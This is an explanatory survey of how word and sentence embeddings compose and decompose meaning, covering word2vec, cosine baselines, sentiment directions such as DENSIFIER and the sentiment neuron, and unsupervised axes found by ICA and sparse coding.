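# Adding and decomposing word and sentence embeddings: what the vectors preserve of meaning

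## What is an embedding, and what would it mean to split one into meaningful parts?

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of real numbers, that a computer model assigns to a word, a phrase, a sentence or an image. A typical embedding has between fifty and a few thousand of these numbers, called coordinates. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings because vectors are easy to compare, and a good model puts texts with similar meanings close together. One can also add vectors, subtract them and measure how far they reach along a given line, and researchers have long asked what these operations do to meaning. In particular, they ask whether a feature such as sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) varies along an identifiable line through the space, and whether the sum of several words' vectors still carries what the words meant.

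### Learning vectors from the company words keep

Word embeddings are built from counts of which words appear near each other. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, defines a word's context window as the k words before it and the k words after it, with k usually between 5 and 10. Counting how often each word falls in the window of each other word gives a large table, the co-occurrence matrix, with one row per word. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar rows because both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot". Each row is as long as the vocabulary, so embedding methods compress it into far fewer numbers, 50 to 300 in the methods Lee describes.

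The best-known method, word2vec, came out of Google in 2013 and never writes the table down. In its skip-gram version, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced, a simple classifier takes each word of a text in turn and predicts the words within a certain range on either side. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability of a context word c near a word w as

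p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_c′ · v_w),

where the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. Here v_w is the vector of w, u_c is a second vector that c has for its role as a neighbour, and the dot product u · v comes from multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors until words that really occur together have high dot products. Because the full sum is expensive, Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with a cheaper task, telling a real neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words. GloVe, another widely used method, instead fits the dot products (plus a constant for each word) to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. In both methods the coordinates matter only through dot products. No part of the training objective refers to the seventeenth coordinate, or asks it to stand for anything.

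### One vector per word, per occurrence or per sentence

Vectors of this kind are called static embeddings because a word has the same vector in every context, so "bank" has one vector for both the side of a river and the business that lends money. Contextual embeddings depend on the surrounding text. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in each sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that the same word receives in different sentences. In the three models studied (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), a single static vector could account on average for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, after correcting for how similar each model's vectors are to one another in general.

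The common way to get one vector for a whole sentence is mean pooling, which averages the contextual vectors of its tokens. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) made it the default in *Sentence-BERT*, but they found that BERT needed further training for it to work well. They scored each method by the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of sentence vectors and human similarity ratings, times 100. Across seven datasets, the mean score was 61.3 for averaged static GloVe vectors, 54.8 for averaged contextual BERT vectors, and 74.9 for averaged BERT vectors after further training on pairs of sentences.

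A mean is a sum divided by the number of terms, so it points in the same direction as the sum. In that narrow sense, every mean-pooled sentence embedding is already a sum of vectors, but those vectors may be static or contextual. Averages of static vectors are identical for "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", as Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) point out in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*. Averages of contextual vectors can differ, because each token's vector can already reflect its place in the sentence. It is therefore a separate, empirical question whether a sentence embedding is close to the sum of the vectors its words would have on their own.

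### Directions and decompositions

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths |x| and |y| keeps them from affecting the comparison. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of the older count-based methods, justifies this by treating only the angle as important.

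A direction is any line through the space, and it usually mixes many coordinates. If d is a vector of length 1 along that line, the dot product x · d gives the position of x on it. Splitting an embedding into parts then means writing it as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_k d_k + r.

The vectors d₁ to d_k come from a dictionary, a fixed set of candidate vectors. These might be the vectors of known words or directions that an algorithm has found. The numbers a₁ to a_k give the amount of each vector. The residual r is the part of x that the decomposition leaves unexplained.

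Such an equation is easy to satisfy, because a dictionary with more members than the space has coordinates can normally rebuild any vector exactly, and in infinitely many ways. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the pieces mean anything. The decomposition becomes informative when it is sparse, meaning it uses only a few members of the dictionary for each vector, and still leaves a small residual. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) reviews earlier work that used sparse coding to turn dense word vectors into longer ones that are mostly zeros and easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn their own dictionary, are the present-day version.

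### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

The individual coordinates of an embedding need not have meanings of their own. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, "good" could be at (1, 1) and "bad" at (−1, −1), while "large" and "small", which differ in size but not in sentiment, could be at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Word | Original coordinates | After a 45-degree clockwise turn |
|---|---|---|
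| good | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| bad | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| large | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| small | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the original coordinates, the first number is 1 for both "good" and "large", so it mixes sentiment with size. The second number mixes them too. The sentiment axis runs diagonally, along (1, 1). If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the first coordinate measures only sentiment and the second only size. The rotation doesn't change any relation between the words. The dot product of "good" and "bad" is still −2, and that of "good" and "large" is still 0.

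The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, so (Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y. In *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, Yin and Shen (2018) treat two embeddings that differ by a rotation as essentially identical, and compare models using the matrix of all dot products. Since skip-gram's objective contains only dot products, it does not favor one orientation over another.

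Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained the same model twice on the Russian Wikipedia and listed, for each coordinate, the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. The lists from the two runs overlapped little. After he rotated both spaces to their principal directions (roughly, those along which the vectors vary most), the lists for the leading directions agreed much better. He also defined a score for how consistently similar words share a coordinate's values, and proved that rotation doesn't change the score's total over all coordinates. A rotation can therefore make a few coordinates more interpretable, but only by making others less so.

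The rotation argument does not prove that a transformer's coordinates are arbitrary, because those coordinates are not all alike. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small set of "rogue" coordinates dominates the cosine similarity of any two tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that a single one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance. If the space were randomly oriented, a direction with so much variance would be unlikely to line up with one axis. The rotation argument still means that we can't assume the coordinates are meaningful, and a coordinate can have large values without representing anything we can name.

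Some models also leave more than the orientation of their vectors undetermined. As Zobnin notes, multiplying all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and its context vectors by the inverse leaves the products between words and contexts unchanged. But this changes the cosines between words unless the matrix is a rotation or reflection, with or without a uniform rescaling. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyzed this problem in a family of linear models and showed that for some of them the cosines are not even unique. Their proof does not cover large language models, but it shows that cosine cannot be treated as meaningful by definition.

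### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that embeddings "add up" or "have a sentiment direction" may have any of these in mind:

- One can read a feature along a direction: the position x · d predicts, say, how positive a text is.
- One can recover the parts from a sum: given only the total of several word vectors, it is possible to work out which words went in.
- The vector of a whole is close to the sum of its parts, a property known as additive composition.
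- The model itself uses the direction, so that moving a vector along it changes what the model goes on to do.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, as two examples show. Suppose a model gave every phrase exactly the sum of its words' vectors in the plane above. Composition would be perfectly additive, but the words could not be recovered from the sum, because "good" plus "bad" and "large" plus "small" both come to (0, 0). Now suppose instead that each word in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Any sum then determines exactly which words were added and how many times. But "good" is no closer to "excellent" than to "gravel", and the model's vector for a phrase could still be unrelated to the sum of its words' vectors.

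Mikolov and colleagues illustrated the claim of additive composition by adding the vectors for "Russian" and "river". The four nearest entries to the sum were Moscow, Volga River, upriver and Russia. (The more famous sum, in which king minus man plus woman lands near queen, concerns differences between words, not phrases.) They also gave the standard counterexample, "Air Canada", which is an airline, a meaning that no natural combination of "air" and "Canada" yields. They therefore treated such phrases as single tokens with their own vectors.

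A feature can be perfectly readable even when composition is not additive. For example, a model could place "not good" where "bad" is, and "not bad" where "good" is. Sentiment would then be easy to read for all four expressions. But for the phrases to be sums of their word vectors, the vector for "not" would have to be (−2, −2) in "not good" and (2, 2) in "not bad".

The difference between reading a property from an embedding and showing that the model uses it matters most for claims about how the model works. The standard tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from embeddings. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information in an easily extracted form, but the model's later layers may not use the direction the probe found. Showing use requires changing the vector and checking whether the model's output changes.

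### Why every similarity score needs a baseline

Much of the evidence on these claims is a cosine similarity, such as 0.9 between a phrase's vector and the sum of its words' vectors. That number is only meaningful when compared with the cosine between unrelated texts, which would be near 0 if vectors pointed in all directions equally. In many models, however, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a tendency called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine.

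Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If vectors were spread evenly through the space, this would suggest that context barely matters. But if two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, it would suggest the opposite, because occurrences of the same word are then less alike than unrelated words. He therefore subtracted the random-pair average at each layer from his similarity scores. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) likewise measures the average over 10,000 random pairs at each layer before interpreting any similarity.

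How high the baseline lies depends heavily on the model. Parupudi measured nineteen encoders (models that turn text into vectors), among them these:

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large and all-MiniLM-L6 were both trained to make cosines reflect meaning, but their baselines are still far apart, so the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six common encoders on the same sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. The encoders ranked the pairs much more reliably, with rank correlations to human ratings between 0.81 and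 0.86 for all six.

The table also suggests that one name covers two different problems. In E5-large no single coordinate dominates, so the high baseline probably comes from an offset that all vectors share, which raises every score but does little harm to the ranking. In GPT-2 a few directions dominate, which distorts the ranking as well. When Parupudi removed the ten most dominant directions from the nine encoders with this second problem, their average rank correlation with the datasets' labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Subtracting a baseline from the scores would not have improved the correlation, because it leaves the order of pairs unchanged. A low average cosine between random pairs also doesn't prove that a space is evenly spread. *IsoScore* (2021) showed that subtracting the mean vector from all the data brings this average to about 0, however uneven the spread remains.

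A shared offset inflates the cosine similarity of sums even more than that of single word vectors. Suppose every word vector consists of a shared offset with squared length 0.7 and an individual part with squared length 0.3, and that the individual parts of different words are unrelated. Two random words then have a cosine of about 0.7. In a sum of n words, the offsets line up and grow in proportion to n, while the individual parts partly cancel and grow only with the square root of n. The expected cosine between two sums with no word in common is about 0.7n / (0.7n + 0.3), which is 0.92 for five words and 0.96 for ten. Two unrelated ten-word sentences would therefore look like near-paraphrases. A fair test of additive composition compares each phrase with the sum of its own words and with sums of the same number of words from randomly chosen other phrases, and counts only the difference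 between the two scores.

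## Can sentiment be read from a single direction?

In the two-dimensional example above, a 45-degree turn produced a coordinate that measured only sentiment. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and nobody knows the right turn in advance, but an algorithm can learn it from words that people have labelled as positive or negative. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) introduced one such method, DENSIFIER. In its simplest form, it condenses the sentiment information in a word's vector into one number.

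### Learning the rotation from labelled words

DENSIFIER starts from finished word vectors, such as those of word2vec, and a lexicon in which each word has the label +1 (positive) or −1 (negative). It then searches for an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. If e_w is the original vector of the word w, its sentiment score is

u_w = P Q e_w,

where P is a matrix that keeps one chosen coordinate of the rotated vector and drops the rest. (P can also keep several coordinates.) With a single coordinate, the score is just q · e_w, where q is one row of Q and has length 1. The score is therefore the word's position along a direction.

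Training should push words with opposite labels apart on this coordinate and pull words with the same label together. For one coordinate, the quantity to minimize is

−α Σ |u_v − u_w| + (1 − α) Σ |u_v − u_w|,

where the first sum runs over pairs of words with different labels, the second over pairs with the same label, and α sets the balance between them.

Adding "magnificent" at (2, 0) and "catastrophic" at (0, −2) to the earlier plane shows how this works. Both words combine sentiment with large size. On the original first coordinate, "good" has the value 1, so it is equally far from "magnificent" and "catastrophic". Along the diagonal, "good" and "magnificent" both score 1.41, while "bad" and "catastrophic" both score −1.41. The distance between words with the same label is zero there, and no other direction gives a larger total distance between words with opposite labels.

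Each training step changes Q slightly, and the result Q′ is generally no longer orthogonal. If Q′ were left uncorrected, training could keep improving the objective just by stretching the space. DENSIFIER therefore uses the singular value decomposition to factor it as Q′ = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix S contains all the stretching. Dropping S leaves Q = U Vᵀ, the orthogonal matrix closest to Q′. Because Q only turns the space, no information is lost, and whatever is not on the sentiment coordinate remains in the others. Rothe and colleagues report that training took less than five minutes in every experiment.

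### How much one number captures

Rothe and colleagues tested the scores on Task 10E of SemEval-2015, a competition in which systems predicted how positive or negative people find 1,315 words and phrases. They used Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that a system orders as people do minus the share it orders the opposite way. DENSIFIER reached .654 and the competition's winner .626, meaning they ordered about 83% and 81% of pairs correctly.

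A single direction did at least as well as the winning system, which fed 600-dimensional embeddings into a nonlinear regression. But the two systems used different embeddings, and DENSIFIER learned from several large lexicons. When Rothe and colleagues trained it on only 77 words from the competition's trial data, its τ was .627, level with the winner's.

A more controlled test kept the embeddings fixed and varied how many coordinates DENSIFIER could use. DENSIFIER scored almost as well with one coordinate as with many. When Rothe and colleagues kept only the first coordinates of the original vectors, performance began to fall once they kept fewer than about 200. So sentiment information is spread over much of the original vector, but one weighted mix of the coordinates is enough to rank words by sentiment. Training a smaller embedding from the start did not preserve performance. On Twitter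 words, 60-dimensional word2vec vectors gave a τ of .568, compared with .661 for 400-dimensional ones.

Ranking single words is easier than judging whole texts. To test the vectors on whole texts, Rothe and colleagues had a neural network classify each text as positive, negative or neutral, using either the original word vectors or shorter ones from DENSIFIER.

| Numbers per word | Accuracy on English tweets | Accuracy on Czech film reviews |
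|---|---|---|
| 400 (original) | .666 | .803 |
| 40 | .662 | .803 |
| 4 | .646 | .771 |

The English losses were not statistically significant, and the network trained 44 times faster with four numbers per word. But the network also received other features, including scores from existing sentiment lexicons, so the table overstates how well it would perform with the four numbers alone.

The method also works for some features other than sentiment. On English news vectors, τ was .623 for concreteness (how far a word refers to something tangible) but only .361 for word frequency. Rothe and colleagues explain the gap by noting that embeddings can learn sentiment from context because negative words tend to occur in negative contexts, but a rare word can occur among common ones. The test may also have contributed to the gap, because they trained the frequency axis to separate the 2,000 most common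 words from words around rank 21,000, then tested it on ordering words within the top 5,000, which is a much finer distinction. Some of the test words had also been in the training set, though, which should have made the task easier.

### A scale between opposite words

A feature axis doesn't always require a labelled lexicon. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, defined each axis with a handful of opposites. For size, they took the vectors of "large", "big" and "huge" and those of "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged all nine differences between the two groups, which is the same as subtracting the mean of one group from the mean of the other. The dot product of "horse" with the resulting vector estimates how big horses are. They call this method semantic projection.

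One study projected GloVe vectors onto feature axes for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, and compared the results with ratings from 25 people per combination. The median correlation was .47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above .5. They ranged from .94 for first names by gender to −.15 for cities by cost. Noisy ratings can't explain most of the low correlations, because the median correlation between two halves of the raters was .94. Positivity was only one of the 17 features, so these results are better evidence about feature axes in general than about sentiment.

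The subtraction was essential. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto only one end of a scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation with human ratings fell to .06. This is probably because the vector for "large" contains much besides size, including whatever it shares with "small" as a common adjective. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, including any offset common to all word vectors.

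The direction also depends on which opposites are used to define it. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same study, compared the nine difference vectors behind each axis. On average, the cosine between one of them and the mean of the other eight was .533, an angle of about 58 degrees. That is far closer than axes for different features, where the cosine was .095, but "large minus small" and "huge minus tiny" are still noticeably different directions. Averaging such vectors gives an estimate of a size direction that depends on the words chosen.

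### A single unit that tracks sentiment

Both of these methods combine many coordinates to get an axis. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that one coordinate of a network was almost enough to read sentiment. They trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The network reads text one byte at a time and updates 4,096 internal numbers, or units, at each step.

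Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the finished network's units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Using a single threshold on one unit, the "sentiment neuron", they correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The network had developed this unit without labels, but they needed labelled reviews to find it.

This is consistent with the rotation argument, which applies to models whose training objective depends only on dot products. The network in this experiment multiplies each unit by its own gating values, so rotating the units would change what it computes. A feature can therefore line up with one unit, but this doesn't explain why sentiment did. The training data probably helped, since whether a reviewer likes a product affects much of the text that follows.

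The network also did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy barely improved after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews had taught the network little about topics such as hospitality and location. Its representations were also clearly worse than those of an earlier sentence-embedding model for predicting how related two image captions are.

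They also changed the unit directly. When they fixed it at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, it produced mostly positive or negative reviews respectively, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, which projecting word vectors onto an axis can't provide. (Researchers have since run related tests on transformers by removing a sentiment direction.)

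### What else the axis measures

Finding a direction that separates positive from negative training words is little evidence that the direction represents sentiment. In a 400-dimensional space, some direction will separate almost any 77 words into two groups, even if the groups are assigned at random. Stronger evidence is that the direction also ranks new words correctly, as DENSIFIER's does. Even then, it may capture more than sentiment, because it reflects whatever distinguishes the two groups of labelled words in a particular body of text.

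The words with the most extreme scores suggest that the direction captures more than opinion. In news text, DENSIFIER's ten most negative words include "angry", "worse" and "bad", but also "delays" and "deaths". The last two name events that news stories report as bad, and a writer can use them without expressing an opinion. Even a headline saying that road deaths have halved would contain one of the most negative words in the lexicon. The ten most positive words include "expertise", "flexibility" and "affordable", which sound more like company announcements than praise.

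Sensitivity to the domain also has advantages, for example when building a sentiment lexicon for Twitter. There, "#blessed" and "#happy" were among the ten most positive words, even though the training lexicon contained no hashtags, and "spam" was among the ten most negative. But the score mixes tone and topic, and the proportions can change from one corpus to another.

Sentiment may also overlap with other features. Rothe and colleagues placed sentiment, concreteness and frequency on separate coordinates of the same rotated space, which forces their axes to be at right angles. They assumed that the three properties don't correlate, and noted that this might not hold for other properties. But scores along axes at right angles can still correlate. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the scores along two directions q and p have covariance qᵀΣp, which can be far from zero even when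 q · p = 0, unless the embeddings spread equally in all directions.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured the overlap between semantic axes in Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. They built 28 axes from the static token vectors that these models take as input, using pairs of opposites such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. The positions of 301 words on these axes correlated with people's ratings of the words at between .3 and .7. Many pairs of axes were nearly at right angles, but many others had cosines between .1 and .3. The more two scales correlated in people's ratings, the higher the cosine between their axes tended to be (r = .76).

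Much of what the axes share seems to be sentiment. Three components captured 40% to 55% of the variance in the 28 scores, compared with about 11% expected for unrelated features, and the bad–good scale contributed most to the first component. The overlap also affected the models' answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also became more likely to describe winter as kind. Across all pairs of axes, these side effects increased with the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

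One way to try to remove the overlap is whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors spread evenly in all directions. When Kozlowski and colleagues tested it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. To the extent that people see kind things as good, removing sentiment from the kindness axis makes it a worse model of what "kind" means. Making the axes perpendicular probably does little harm for sentiment and word frequency, but it would be a poor choice for sentiment and beauty.

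### Sentiment axes in current embedding models

Recent work applies the same idea to whole sentences, usually with a simpler method than DENSIFIER's. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, averaged the embeddings of 204 positive sentences, subtracted the average of 168 negative ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This is meant to cancel out everything unrelated to sentiment. On English and Danish literary texts, positions along this direction had a rank correlation of .66 with human ratings. The best ready-made sentiment classifier they tested reached .60, and tools that look words up in a list reached about .50.

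The comparison was not quite even, because the labelled sentences came from the same literary corpus as the test. In a follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building one axis from the literary corpus, one from Facebook posts and one from a mixed collection of letters, blogs, news and other texts, then testing each axis on all three. Using an axis from another corpus lowered the correlation by at most .04, and all correlations were between .64 and .70. An axis derived partly from 19th-century Danish hymns worked nearly as well on Facebook posts as one derived from Facebook posts. If the axis mainly captured the topics of its training corpus, it should have transferred much worse. The study used only one embedding model and two closely related languages.

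It also found that sentiment is not quite a straight line. If it were, the average neutral sentence would lie somewhere on the line between the average negative and the average positive sentence. Let v be the unit vector along that line and n the vector from the negative average to the neutral one. The part of n that lies off the line is

n − (n · v) v.

For the literary corpus, this remainder was large enough to curve the cloud of sentences, hence the banana in the title. Some deviation is expected, because three averages in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never fall exactly on a line. Still, neutral sentences seem to share something besides a lack of sentiment, and a single score can't express it.

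A sentiment axis can also come from emotion labels. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) derives one axis from texts labelled positive or negative, as above, and another from vectors for eight emotions, by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. It then uses the cosine between the two axes to check whether they point in a similar direction.

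A linear probe for two classes also uses a single direction, since it checks whether w · x + b is above zero. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, trained such probes on eleven recent embedding models to separate positive from negative sentences in film reviews. He also measured how much the models' cosine similarities reflect sentiment, by subtracting the average cosine of opposite-sentiment sentence pairs from that of same-sentiment pairs.

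| Model | Year | Probe accuracy | Cosine difference | Variance along the sentiment axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4% | .015 | 2.4% |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7% | .023 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3% | .029 | 4.3% |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8% | .034 | 6.6% |

Sentiment has become much easier to read from these models, but it has hardly any influence on their similarity scores. The last column, which gives the share of the total variance along the line between the average positive and the average negative sentence, helps explain why. In a space of 1,024 coordinates such as E5-large's, the average direction holds about 0.1%, so 6.7% is a lot for one direction. But a cosine adds up contributions from all directions, and the other 93% of the variance outweighs it. A search of product reviews for complaints about a feature may therefore return praise for it.

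Moghadasi suggests that training is responsible, because models learn to place sentences on the same topic close together, and "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" share a topic. But when he ran the same measurement for the topics of news articles, which this kind of training should emphasize, the cosine difference was still only .02 to .08, which gives some reason for caution about his explanation. As he acknowledges, the size of the difference also depends on how narrow a cone each model's vectors occupy, so a small value is weak evidence by itself. Rankings avoid this problem, and they support his main point. When he ranked sentences by cosine similarity in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the average precision for finding others with the same sentiment was 64.3%, compared with about 50% by chance.

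Researchers already use such axes in practice. *From Tone to Trajectory* (2026) traces the tone of monetary policy statements with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters, by projecting the contextual vector of every token onto a sentiment axis. This relies on a simple property of projections. For any direction d,

d · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (d · x₁ + … + d · xₙ)/n,

so the sentiment score of a mean-pooled text is exactly the average of its tokens' scores, as long as the model doesn't rescale the pooled vector afterwards. Since the token vectors are contextual, these scores can also reflect negation: the score of "good" may itself change when "not" comes before it.

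## Do embeddings have meaningful axes that nobody labelled in advance?

To find a sentiment axis, DENSIFIER needs a labelled lexicon and semantic projection needs pairs of opposites, so neither method can find a feature that nobody has thought to look for. Finding axes without labels requires some other reason to prefer one orientation of the axes over another. Skip-gram's training objective doesn't provide one, but the vectors may be distributed in a way that makes some directions stand out.

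### Looking for the least Gaussian directions

Zobnin got more consistent word lists by rotating to the directions of highest variance, a method called principal component analysis (PCA). However, such a direction can still mix several features. Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the vectors, which makes their variance equal in every direction. It then rotates them until the distribution of values along each axis is as far as possible from a Gaussian, or bell curve.

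The reason for avoiding bell curves is that mixtures tend toward them. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis. For positions z with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of z⁴ minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and large when most values are near zero and a few are extreme. A feature that is present in one word out of 100 and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. With two independent features of this kind, a direction at an angle θ from the first toward the second has an excess kurtosis of

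95 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

This is 95 along either feature's own axis and only 47.5 halfway between them, so the least Gaussian directions are the features' axes. If both features were Gaussian, the value would be 0 at every angle and ICA could not tell those axes from any other directions. ICA could therefore have more trouble finding a feature that varies gradually, as sentiment may, than a topic that few words belong to.

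In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and named each axis after its highest-scoring word. "Ferrari" scored high on the axes [cars] and [italian], and "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese]. They then kept only the few largest components of each word and set the rest to zero. On average across analogy and word similarity tasks, ICA's components preserved performance better than those of PCA and two other methods.

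They also ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They matched the axes using translated words and found counterparts across languages for topics such as first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. PCA axes matched much less well. English axes also had counterparts in BERT's contextual vectors and in five image models. Some agreement was to be expected for one of the image models, which had learned to match pictures with text, but others had no such training.

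Word translation better shows how much the languages share. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked up English words in five other languages by comparing their positions on the matched ICA axes. The nearest word was a correct translation 19% of the time with one collection of vectors and 43% with another. PCA managed 1% and 2%, while supervised methods, which learned from translation pairs, reached about 85% and 79%. The study describes ICA as comparable to the supervised methods, but it was comparable to only one of them, and only after a random linear transformation had distorted the vectors. The languages do share axes, but these leave out much of what distinguishes one word from another.

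### Recoding words with a larger dictionary

ICA can't return more axes than the space has coordinates, so 300-dimensional vectors give at most 300. Sparse coding removes this limit by using a larger dictionary. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of which were zero. Their method chooses a dictionary D and, for each word i, a list of amounts aᵢ that together minimize

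Σ |xᵢ − D aᵢ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|₁ + τ |D|².

The first term measures the residuals. The second penalizes using many dictionary vectors at once, where |aᵢ|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the word's amounts. The third keeps the dictionary vectors short. Without it, the method could shrink the amounts just by lengthening the dictionary vectors.

The second term determines which rotation the method favors. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, "good" has the coordinates (1, 1), whose absolute values add up to 2. After the 45-degree turn, its coordinates are (1.41, 0), and the sum falls to 1.41. The sums for "bad", "large" and "small" fall by the same amount, so the penalty is lower for these words on the axes that separate sentiment from size. But for "magnificent", which combines both features, the sum rises from 2 to 2.83. The method therefore relies on most words having only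 a few of the features.

Another way to pick an orientation is to forbid negative values. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, argue that this matches how people describe things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. SPINE is an early sparse autoencoder that rewrites a word's 300 numbers as 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Its training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on any unit whose average value exceeds 0.15 and a penalty of z(1 − z) on each value z, which is zero only when z is 0 or 1.

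In SPINE's version of word2vec, for example, one of the strongest axes for "remote" has "villages" and "huts" among its top words, another has "mountainous" and "hilly", and a third has "button", "click" and "keyboard". In the original word2vec vectors, one of the strongest coordinates for "remote" has the top words "microsoft", "sr", "malaysia", "jan" and "cruisers". A drawback of non-negative axes is that they have no opposite end, so positive and negative sentiment would each need their own axis.

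### Can people tell what an axis is about?

The usual test of whether an axis is interpretable is word intrusion. The experimenter takes the four or five highest-scoring words on an axis and adds an intruder, a word that scores low on this axis but high on another. A person then sees the words in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. In an example from Faruqui and colleagues, the words are "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", and "identity" is the intruder. If the top words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and with five words they will be right 20% of the time.

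Subramanian and colleagues ran the test with crowdworkers on 300 axes for each set of vectors, taking the majority answer of three people.

| Starting vectors | Original coordinates | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

People did barely better than chance on the original coordinates, as we would expect from the rotation argument. The comparison between the two sparse methods is less clear, because Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximize an automatic measure of how well an axis's top words fit together, while Faruqui and colleagues had chosen theirs for performance on a word similarity task.

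Results also depend heavily on which axes people see. In the original test by Faruqui and colleagues, judges found the intruder 57% of the time with dense vectors and 71% with sparse ones, both far higher than the rates in the table. That test used only the 25 axes with the highest variance from each set of vectors, whereas the later one drew axes at random. This difference in selection probably explains much of the gap, although the two tests also used different word vectors.

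A more basic weakness is that the test covers only the top of each axis. SPINE's training vocabulary had 15,000 words, and its target average of 0.15 allows a unit to be fully active for about 2,250 of them, but judges see only four. An axis could have "algebra", "theorem", "equations" and "calculus" at the top and unrelated words just below, and it would still pass. The intruder doesn't expose this problem, because it comes from the bottom half of the ranking. A good score shows that the extreme words have a theme, but the theme may not explain a typical word's position.

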